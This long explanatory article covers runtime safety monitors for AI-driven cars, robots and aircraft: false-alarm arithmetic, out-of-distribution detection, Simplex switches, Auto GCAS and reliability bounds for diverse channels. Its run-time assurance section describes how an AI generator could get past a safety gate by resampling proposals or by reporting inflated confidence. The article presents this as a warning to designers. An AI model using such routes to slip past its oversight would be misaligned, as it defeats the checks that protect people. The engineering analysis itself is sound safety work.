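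The last gap matters in a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. A tracking program keeps the vehicle on its list between frames and drops it after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that checks the tracker's list would therefore have five frames left when the vehicle disappeared from it. A monitor that checks the detector's own boxes could respond after the first miss, with 13 frames left, but it would also have to respond to every brief, harmless miss.

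Smoothing reduces false alarms but causes such delays. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a roadworks warning system with a threshold of 0.7 to start the warning and 0.45 to end it, so a score that fluctuates around a single value does not repeatedly switch the warning on and off. The plain detector produced 12.3 false positives an hour, and a version with the two thresholds produced 5.1. The warnings started a median of 1.3 seconds from the correct moment, some early and some late.

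Robots also need a check for steady errors, because they can carry out the wrong movement smoothly. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore combines two checks. One detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much the robot's planned actions change from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress with its task. Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does, so in the worst case it raises more false alarms than either check would alone.

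### Unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

Engineers write range, agreement and consistency rules from their knowledge of the world. Other checks learn what is normal from data. The simplest rejects any output whose confidence score is below a threshold, such as 0.7. An out-of-distribution detector, such as the image-statistics monitor for runways, rejects unfamiliar inputs. Both rely on the assumption that networks make most of their mistakes when their confidence is low or the input is unfamiliar.

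A confidence threshold doesn't filter out mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Some of the errors that Kang and colleagues caught in street video had confidence scores at about the 94th percentile of all the detector's boxes. A threshold high enough to remove those errors would also have removed nearly all the other boxes.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish detecting errors from detecting unfamiliar inputs in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A perfect error monitor accepts exactly the inputs that the network answers correctly. A perfect out-of-distribution detector accepts every input from the same distribution as the training data, whether or not the network answers it correctly. The detector will therefore pass errors on familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right.

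The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened the test pictures for a network that sorts small images into ten categories, and its accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then to 55 and 38. There is no way to tell from the pictures at which step they stopped resembling the training data.

The researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector on 27 test sets and two networks. In the most favourable tests, the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the network's categories, so every answer to them was wrong and the detector caught them all. It still missed more than 7 percent of all errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, or when the researchers had deliberately changed them to fool the network.

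The 7 percent figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 6 percent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 errors and misses 600, about 6 percent of all errors. If only 100 images in 10,000 are unfamiliar, which is closer to what a car encounters on its usual roads, the detector catches 100 errors and misses 594, or 86 percent.

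The runway experiment also shows that a monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs without separating wrong outputs from right ones. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog, the image-statistics monitor rejected 96 percent of the images the network got wrong, but also 94 percent of those it got right, so it was detecting fog rather than errors. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, it rejected only 16 percent of the wrong images and 22 percent of the right ones, which left errors slightly more common among the accepted images than among all the blurred images. The researchers accept heavy rejection of abnormal images because, they argue, such conditions are rare.

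Dario and colleagues judge monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues recommended. They also adopt a training technique from the earlier paper, in which the monitor learns what is normal only from examples the network gets right. In the original tests, this raised the average share of errors caught by one monitor from 75 to 77 percent and barely changed the share of its alarms that were real.

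A benchmark for unfamiliar objects can count a useful alarm as a mistake. In *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), a second vision model examines the same image and confirms or rejects each box from a detector. The second model failed to confirm 5 percent of the boxes that the benchmark counted as familiar objects. Nearly all of these (4.73 of the 5 percentage points) were detector errors, such as a wrong label or a box with nothing in it, so a safety monitor would be right to flag them.

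Later work has raised doubts about whether these detectors measure unfamiliarity at all. Many of them use the network's own uncertainty or internal features, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that high uncertainty and unusual features are not the same as an unfamiliar input. A network may be uncertain about a blurred picture of a common object yet give a confident answer when shown a strange one. They find that larger models and more training data do not remove the mismatch.

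*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 versions of one type of image network. As the networks became more accurate on familiar images, average detection of unfamiliar ones first improved and then worsened. An operator who replaces a network with a more accurate version therefore cannot assume that the old monitor will work as well as before.

One newer approach checks for the specific evidence an answer should rest on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies internal features that a landing network relies on and proposes discarding the network's answer when those features are absent. This is meant to catch cases where an image looks normal and the network gives a confident answer, but the features are missing.

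Reading internal values over several frames helps a little. *TRIM* (2026) tests such a monitor on a network that locates objects in three dimensions. Its best version had a false-alarm rate of 24 percent when catching half of the errors. The rate rose to 50 percent when catching 80 percent of errors, and to 76 percent when catching 95 percent. At 99 percent, every version had a false-alarm rate above 90 percent and was hardly better than rejecting everything. In a separate comparison at the 95 percent level, using eight frames instead of one cut the false-alarm rate from 83 percent to 77 percent.

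### Better results on robots

Recent studies of monitors for robots report much better figures. The robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that reads a model's internal features caught 99 percent of 77 failed attempts and raised false alarms on 3 percent of 88 successful ones. *OGAM* (2026) monitors which objects the model's attention falls on. Across four models, it detected 87 to 100 percent of failures and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 percent of successful attempts. Its developers caution that these rates do not guarantee a limit on false stops in future use.

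The task is easier in one respect, because a failing attempt can last many seconds and an alarm at any point counts as a detection, whereas a car's monitor may have to judge a single frame. In the study of internal features, the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. The *OGAM* monitor took a median of 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the model. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) therefore measures the average time to detection as well as the false-alarm rate, though its average leaves out failures that never trigger an alarm. Even an early alarm may not help if the robot can no longer recover, so *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates the interventions that follow.

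The test conditions were also favourable because failures were common. In the test with 77 failures, almost half of the attempts failed, so about 96 percent of the alarms were real. In the *OGAM* tests, rewording the instructions reduced one model's success rate from 100 percent to 48 percent. A robot good enough for a factory should fail far less often, so a larger share of alarms would be false if the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed the same.

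### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a detector's outputs is a dangerous failure. A monitor catches 95 percent of these failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the good outputs, which is far better than any of the perception monitors above. In a million outputs:

- 100 are failures, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5.
- 999,900 are good, of which 9,999 trigger a false alarm.

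The monitor therefore raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about one in 106. A detector that processes ten images a second would trigger around 360 false alarms an hour. If each one applied the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily about every ten seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent.

A pass from the monitor is more useful than an alarm. Only 5 of the 989,906 outputs that pass are failures, or about one in 198,000, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. An accepted output is therefore about 20 times less likely to be a failure, but a driver who receives the alarms will soon learn to ignore them.

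The same arithmetic applies to the robots. If a monitor detects 99 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 3 percent of successful attempts, and the robot fails once in 1,000 attempts, only about one alarm in 31 is real. Almost every alarm was real in the laboratory because the robots failed more often there, not because the monitor worked better.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but each extra frame delays the response to a real failure. The reduction is also limited because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is likely to cause it in the next. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1 percent per frame would give three in a row only once in a million.

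A single failure rate can also mislead, because it averages over very different conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) make this point in presenting *CUBICS*, a method that estimates a neural network's reliability separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain and darkness. Suppose the detector fails on one output in 100 in heavy rain and on one in 100,000 in clear weather. With the same monitor, about half of the alarms in rain would be real, compared with about one in 1,050 in clear weather. These figures assume that the monitor performs equally well in both conditions, but rain on the lens may disturb the monitor as well as the detector.

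## What must happen after a monitor raises an alarm?

Even a correct alarm reduces risk only if the system can respond safely and in time. A monitor might correctly report that the car's detector has frozen, but too late for the car to stop before hitting a pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to decide what the system should do after an alarm and work out how long it takes from the fault to the end of the response.

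### The timing condition

To prevent harm, a monitor and its response have to satisfy this condition:

detection time + reaction time < time from fault to harm

Detection time runs from the fault to the alarm, and reaction time runs from the alarm until the response takes effect. The time to harm ends at the last moment when the response can still work. For a braking car, that moment comes well before the impact.

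Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its detector freezes, and its only monitor is a watchdog with a 500-millisecond deadline. The car covers up to 15 metres before the alarm. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, it covers another 9 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a typical figure for a dry road, it then needs 56 metres to stop. The watchdog can prevent a collision only if the obstacle was at least 80 metres away when the detector froze.

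If a stationary lorry is 75 metres ahead, the car must start braking within about 0.6 seconds to avoid hitting it, but detection and reaction take 0.8 seconds. Braking late still reduces the impact speed from 108 km/h to about 33 km/h.

Slower monitors and slower responses quickly add to the stopping distance. At ten frames a second, waiting for three alarms in a row adds 6 metres. If the response is to warn a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react, that adds 45 metres. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains that the usual collision avoidance system on airliners also relies on human reactions, since it warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre. Cutting the watchdog's deadline to 200 milliseconds saves only 9 metres, because most of the 80 metres is braking distance.

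### Simplex and the recoverable region

The Simplex architecture puts the timing condition into the design by handing over control while a rescue is still possible. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network that nobody has managed to verify.
- A fallback controller does something much simpler, such as braking hard in a straight line, and engineers can check it thoroughly.
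- A switch decides which controller's commands reach the machine.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one of a family of designs that override unsafe commands during operation. ASTM F3269, a standard for drones, grew out of Simplex.

The switch depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The recoverable region is the set of all recoverable states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent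 the crash.

For a car approaching a wall, the region has a simple formula. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration that the brakes can achieve, the state is recoverable when

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car two feet from the wall can stop in time only below about 7 miles per hour. At 30 metres per second, it needs 56 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs 112 metres, so a switch set for dry roads would act far too late. The recoverable region therefore depends on the fallback controller and the conditions.

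At each step, a basic Simplex switch works as follows:

1. It takes the command that the AI proposes and predicts the state that would result one step later.
2. It checks whether that state is in the recoverable region.
3. If it is, the switch lets the command through. If not, it uses the fallback controller's command instead.

If the car starts in the region, it stays there, because any command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, and so does the fallback controller's command, by the definition of the region. The proof doesn't depend on how good the AI is, but it does assume that the prediction is accurate, so designers add a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common method, which is to shrink the region by the maximum change in the state in one step. If the switch runs ten times a second and the AI can accelerate at 3 metres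 per second squared, the margin is about 4 metres. The switch would then act at 60 metres from the wall, or 69 metres with the delay in the brakes included.

This is why the safety argument depends more on the switching rule than on how accurately a monitor detects the AI's mistakes. Suppose a monitor catches 99.9 percent of wrong commands but typically raises the alarm when an obstacle is 40 metres away. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would still be doing about 72 km/h when it hit the obstacle, so nearly every alarm would come too late to prevent a collision. The switching rule doesn't check whether a command is right. It lets the AI accelerate pointlessly on an empty road and sometimes overrides a sensible command, but the car can always stop in time.

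However, the switch needs accurate information about the car's surroundings. If it gets its list of obstacles from the detector, it will not account for a pedestrian the detector misses. Unless the switch has another source of information, Simplex therefore protects a car much better from bad driving decisions than from missed obstacles.

### Finding the region

The hard part of building a Simplex system is finding the recoverable region. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the design of the switching logic the key challenge, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes this design as limited by how well engineers can characterise the region. The fallback controller takes over needlessly if the estimated region is too small, and too late if it is too large.

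One method is to calculate the region in advance. This leaves little to compute during operation, but for complicated machines the calculation can be intractable, or give a region much smaller than the true one. The alternative is for the computer to simulate, at each step during operation, what would happen if the fallback controller took over. It checks that the machine would stay within its limits until it reached a condition already known to be safe. For a car this might be standing still at the roadside, and for a spacecraft a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the simulation becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs. Some designs therefore predict a range of possible outcomes. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calculates all the positions its vehicle could reach, and switches to the fallback if any overlaps an obstacle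 or a position that another vehicle could reach.

Simulation can remove the need for a trusted fallback controller. The controller proposes an escape route, and a separate check confirms that the route is safe before the system relies on it. If the controller later fails to find a new route, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

The switch has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the switching logic and the fallback controller execute in every control cycle. An operating system crash that stops either one removes the protection. A watchdog is useful here because it detects the failure that matters, a program that stops running. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend plausibility checks on the data the switch receives.

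Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If it returns as soon as the state is safe, control may flip back and forth near the edge of the safe region, which wears out machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. Keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met avoids this but makes the interruption longer.

### Can the AI be replaced without a new safety case?

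The Simplex proof doesn't depend on the AI's quality, so a manufacturer might hope to retrain or replace the AI without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out when that is justified. It is a draft (version 0.5) and contains proofs but no experiments. The paper calls the AI a "generator", because the AI generates proposed actions, and calls the switch a "gate".

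The argument can rest on the gate alone under three conditions:

- At each step, the gate determines a set of permitted actions, and with high probability every action in the set is safe. "Safe" here means that the action respects the system's limits and leaves the fallback able to take over.
- The AI has no way to control the machine except through the gate.
- Designers have shown in advance that executing only permitted actions, or handing over to the fallback, keeps the system within its limits, except with a small probability η.

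Wan and colleagues then prove that, whatever AI proposes the actions,

P(violation during the run) ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the system's state is ever wrong. Each ε is the chance that, at one step, the gate permits an action that its own estimate does not support. If the gate checks this correctly and without randomness, every ε is zero. No term describes the AI, so the limit holds even if someone replaces the AI mid-run with one that is trying to cause harm.

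This argument fails under a common way of certifying gates. Engineers test each proposed action separately and show that the gate wrongly accepts an unsafe one at most, say, 5 percent of the time. But many AI planners propose another action when the gate rejects the first, or generate several and use one that passes. If every available action is unsafe and the tests make independent errors, the chance that at least one unsafe action passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, after ten proposals and 92 percent after 50.

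This can happen even if the AI isn't malicious, since it only has to try again. The inflation disappears if the tests always err together, but a designer can't rely on that without evidence. The remedy is to certify the whole permitted set, so that no choice from it can be unsafe.

Wan and colleagues also warn against waiving the check when the AI reports high confidence. An AI that always reported high confidence could then bypass the gate. Using the AI's suggestions only to narrow the permitted set does no harm.

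A second theorem limits what any gate can do when it cannot observe everything. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let α be the chance that the gate permits something unsafe in the second situation, and β the chance that it refuses the action in the first. Let δ measure how well the gate's information separates the situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they are always distinguishable. Then

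α + β + δ ≥ 1

In the car, the action might be to continue at full speed, and the two situations might be an empty road and a road with a pedestrian whom no sensor picks up, so δ is 0. A gate that permits full speed at most 1 percent of the time when the pedestrian is there would have to refuse it on at least 99 percent of empty roads. Even if δ were 0.5, it would have to refuse on at least 49 percent. No gate can avoid this trade-off, but the designer can fence the road to keep pedestrians off it, or have the car drive slowly enough to be safe in both situations.

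The replaceability result is useful mainly because it shows how much the rest of the system must do. The proof assumes that the system can determine which actions are safe and has a fallback that works. Meeting those two assumptions is most of the difficulty for a car in traffic.

The third condition is also strict, because it has to hold for every possible AI, including one that triggers the fallback constantly. Suppose an emergency stop on a motorway carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash from behind. An AI that causes one stop a month adds a yearly crash risk of about 0.1 percent. A worse AI that causes ten a day adds about 31 percent, even if the gate never makes a mistake. That fallback would not be safe enough for the AI to be freely replaceable. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say that these architectures are meant to increase confidence in safety, but that some confidence in the main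 controller is still needed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The paper is a research agenda, so it does not yet show that such a layer works in practice.

### A system that has saved pilots

The best-known success of this approach is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit alarm sounded, and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Both warnings were correct, but the pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft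 less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the average speed of the descent.

Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the high-performance controller. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to keep predicting the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at that moment. When that path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer, the autopilot takes over. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

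The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says the F-35 has had it since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also due to install it on the Super Hornet and the Growler. The hazard it addresses, flying a working aircraft into the ground, accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

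JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, so the figure is not independent. It also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, a save is much stronger evidence than a year without alarms, because the danger arose and the response worked. In the 2016 case, the pilot was unconscious and the plane was diving, so it would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

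The designers of the collision avoidance system worried as much about unnecessary interventions as about missed ones. They ranked the requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Pilots could turn the system off and lose all its protection, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make them do so.

To decide how late the ground collision avoidance system should act, the designers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance.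 *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes the general aim as a "timely and aggressive" intervention.

Acting this late leaves little room for errors in the map or the predicted path. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying, which interrupts them less but also protects them less. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a component it relies on has failed. These limits protect pilots from a dangerous automatic manoeuvre, but they also mean that pilots can't assume the system is ready to act just because it is quiet.

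The record of Auto GCAS shows that a simple monitor and a simple response can prevent deaths, but it is weaker evidence about AI controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and that a human does the flying. The ground is also unusually easy to monitor because it stays still and appears on a map, unlike the pedestrians a car must avoid.

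### When there is no ready safe state

An aircraft has to keep flying after a monitor raises an alarm. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft can use a circling path, clear of terrain and traffic, as its known safe condition. But it can circle only while it has fuel, so the fallback also needs a way to land. Circling only postpones the problem if the landing depends on the same AI that set off the alarm.

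A manoeuvre that avoids one hazard may create another. For example, an aircraft that climbs away from the ground could enter the path of a second aircraft. When each hazard has its own monitor, a common approach is to deal with the most urgent hazard first, so a drone might leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but Hobbs and colleagues say it costs much more and takes longer to build.

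According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), no response is safe in every situation, and an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. For example, a robot helping someone out of bed may need to lower them gently before it stops. If the monitor cut the power instead, it would meet a requirement for an emergency stop, but the robot would drop the person.

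Returning a clinical AI's work to staff after an alarm is safe only if enough staff are available. Suppose a hospital receives 400 scans a day. An AI clears the plainly normal ones and leaves 250 for the radiologists, who could read 300. If a monitor finds that the AI has started to miss tumours, the hospital can switch it off at once, but the backlog will then grow by 100 scans a day. After five days, a new scan would wait more than a day and a half unless staff moved it up the queue. The hospital could keep more radiologists in reserve or send scans elsewhere, but it has to arrange this before the alarm.

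A software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using other programs, can reach a point where both stopping and continuing are harmful. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each original as it goes. Stopping is safe before the first deletion. Halfway through, stopping leaves the records split between two systems, and continuing may destroy more of them. Even if the monitor raises an alarm immediately after a bad deletion, the operator can restore the records only if they made a full copy beforehand.

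A faulty payment or email can cause harm almost immediately, so the monitor has to check it before the system sends it. Operators can also make more states recoverable by holding payments for an hour or marking records as deleted before erasing them. The delay gives the monitor time to detect a fault, but someone still has to be able to cancel the action before the delay ends.

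## How much risk reduction can a monitor be credited with?

Even if every alarm leads to a response that works, a monitor removes only part of a system's risk. To estimate how much, an engineer has to know what share of the dangerous failures the monitor could detect, and how likely the monitor is to fail when one of them happens. A high coverage figure does not establish either one. But if a monitor is simple enough that it may contain no design faults, a short proof supports the claim that it greatly reduces risk.

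### Partial coverage

A watchdog might detect 99 percent of timing and sequence faults, the usual figure for the highest grade in IEC 61508. If those faults cause 5 percent of the car detector's dangerous failures, the watchdog detects 4.95 percent of the total (0.99 × 0.05). A detector that failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours without the watchdog would do so about once in 10,500 hours with it. Even a flawless watchdog would detect only 5 percent, because the other 95 percent of failures don't stop the signal it monitors.

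The same arithmetic works for a set of checks. For each kind of failure, the engineer multiplies its share of all dangerous failures by the coverage of the relevant check, then adds the results. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of dangerous failure | Share of all dangerous failures | Check | Coverage | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and sequence faults | 5% | Watchdog | 99% | 4.95% |
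| Corrupted weights | 5% | Checksum | 99% | 4.95% |
| Wrong output from an intact network | 90% | Plausibility check | 20% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | | | 27.9% |

The plausibility check has by far the lowest coverage, yet it removes almost twice as many failures as the other two checks together. Raising its coverage from 20 to 31 percent would remove as many additional failures as those two checks do now. If the car's response prevents harm after only half of the alarms, the total risk reduction falls to about 14 percent.

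The shares are harder to find than the coverages. An engineer can measure a watchdog's coverage by inserting faults into a computer on a bench, but the shares depend on how the whole system fails on the road.

### Two complex channels

A more ambitious design adds a second neural network that also looks for pedestrians, and the car brakes if either network reports one. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system and each of its parts a channel. The two networks' misses are likely to be related, because some pedestrians are harder to detect than others, and a pedestrian who is hard for one network is often hard for the other. So if each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, both will probably miss more than the one in a million expected if their misses were unrelated.

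Let θA be the chance that channel A fails on a particular case, and θB the same for channel B. Both vary from case to case. Their averages over all cases are pA and pB, the overall failure probabilities of the two channels. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen case is

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. Suppose that both networks fail only on the hardest 1 percent of cases, and that each fails there one time in ten, independently of the other:

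- Each network fails in 0.01 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 1,000.
- Both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 10,000.
- The product pA × pB is one in a million, so the covariance accounts for 99 percent of the joint failures.

The second network is still well worth having, because it catches nine of every ten pedestrians that the first one misses. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about conventional software. In experiments, adding a second, separately developed program could bring a considerable benefit on average, even though the programs did not fail independently. Some engineers had taken this lack of independence to mean that a second program was of little use. The experiments did not provide a way to tell how large the benefit is for a particular pair of programs.

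The formula doesn't provide one either, because engineers rarely know the covariance. They could estimate it by counting joint failures, but if these occur once in 10,000 cases, it takes about 100,000 cases to see ten of them. With that much data, they can estimate the joint failure rate without the formula.

### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by requiring one channel to be extremely simple. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down.

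The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the system's target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system does much less, and its hard-wired circuits work without software, so its designers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that claim as certain, but might accept that it was probably true.

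Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. As before, pA is the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. B's failure probability, pB, drops out of the argument. In its place is PB, B's probability of imperfection, which is the chance that B contains any design fault that could ever make it fail. The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
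2. A perfect B never fails. The system can therefore fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand. The chance of both is therefore the product of the two probabilities.

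The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × PB

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The covariance is zero because B's imperfection is the same on every demand, so it can't be more common on hard demands.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a version of step 4 with two urns. One holds a ball for every possible demand, black if A fails on it. The other holds a ball for every program developers might have written for channel B, black if the program falls short of the required standard. Building the system means drawing one ball from the program urn, and each demand means drawing one from the demand urn, with neither draw affecting the other.

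The figure of one failure in 100,000 demands is an average over all 100 plants, and a particular plant could do worse. With the numbers above, 99 of the plants would have a secondary system that never fails through a design fault. Nobody knows which plant is the remaining one, but it might get no benefit from its secondary system, and its protection could then fail once in 1,000 demands.

### What "perfect" has to mean

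Littlewood and Rushby use "perfect" in a narrow sense. A perfect channel never has a critical failure, though it may break some of its detailed requirements. The proof needs perfection to have three properties:

- It guarantees that the channel won't fail on the demand at hand. Without this, step 2 would not rule out failures by a perfect B.
- It belongs to the channel as a whole and does not vary with the demand. Step 4 depends on this.
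- The uncertainty about it is a chance in the world, like that of a coin landing heads, and not a gap in the assessor's knowledge that more evidence could close.

A valid proof of correctness for B is evidence that B is perfect, but it can't substitute for perfection. Like perfection, it applies to the whole channel. But it shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the program can still fail, so the first property is missing. The third is missing too, because further study could reveal whether the specification is wrong.

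A low but nonzero failure rate does not lower the bound either. If B is known to fail once in a million demands, it is certainly imperfect, so PB is 1 and the bound is pA. This is the same bound as without B, even though B may be very useful.

### Shared doubts

The proof treats pA and PB as known, but in practice assessors have to estimate them, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in a test, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the plant requires, which could also have affected B.

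Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, C, that some shared fault ruins both channels. They assume that the system then fails on every demand. If C absorbs all the linked doubts, the bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × PB

where pA and PB are now the assessors' estimates for the case without a shared fault. With C at 10⁻⁵, pA at 10⁻³ and PB at 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. The shared doubt contributes half of this.

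Making the channels more reliable soon has little effect on the total. If pA and pB both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only halve, because C would still be 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think a value as low as 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for shared faults alone, but prefer 10⁻⁵ as a cautious figure. UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends the same limit for common-cause faults.

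Some developers claim much more. Zhao and colleagues report a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK European Pressurised Reactor. To reach that figure with this formula, an assessor would have to put the chance of any shared fault below one in a billion.

Littlewood and Rushby accept that C may be too crude for such systems, because it mixes real shared faults with the assessors' linked doubts. They describe an alternative without C, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent confident that PB is below 10⁻⁴. The assessor can then be at least 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, however the two doubts are linked. But the rule does not limit how high the failure probability could be within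 the remaining 15 percent of doubt, so it gives no average failure probability.

### The version for monitored systems

A reactor's protection system acts only on rare demands, whereas the car's detector works all the time and a monitor checks it as it runs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore replace failures per demand with failures per hour. The same proof, applied to a very short interval, gives

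rate of missed failures ≤ M1 + FA × PB1

FA is the rate at which the main system fails dangerously, and PB1 is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it miss a failure. M1 is the rate of missed failures caused by parts that the main system and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

Suppose the main system fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times per hour and PB1 is 10⁻³. Without shared parts, the monitor would cut the rate a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁷ per hour. If shared parts cause 10⁻⁶ missed failures per hour, the total rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a reduction of only about 90-fold. The table shows what further improvements would achieve.

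| Design | M1 per hour | FA × PB1 per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shared parts ten times less likely to cause a missed failure | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Proving and testing the monitor further would reduce the total by 8 percent, while improving the shared parts would reduce it by 82 percent. A Simplex switch, for example, could have a very low PB1, because its braking rule is short enough for engineers to check thoroughly. But if it gets its list of obstacles from the detector, every pedestrian the detector misses counts towards M1.

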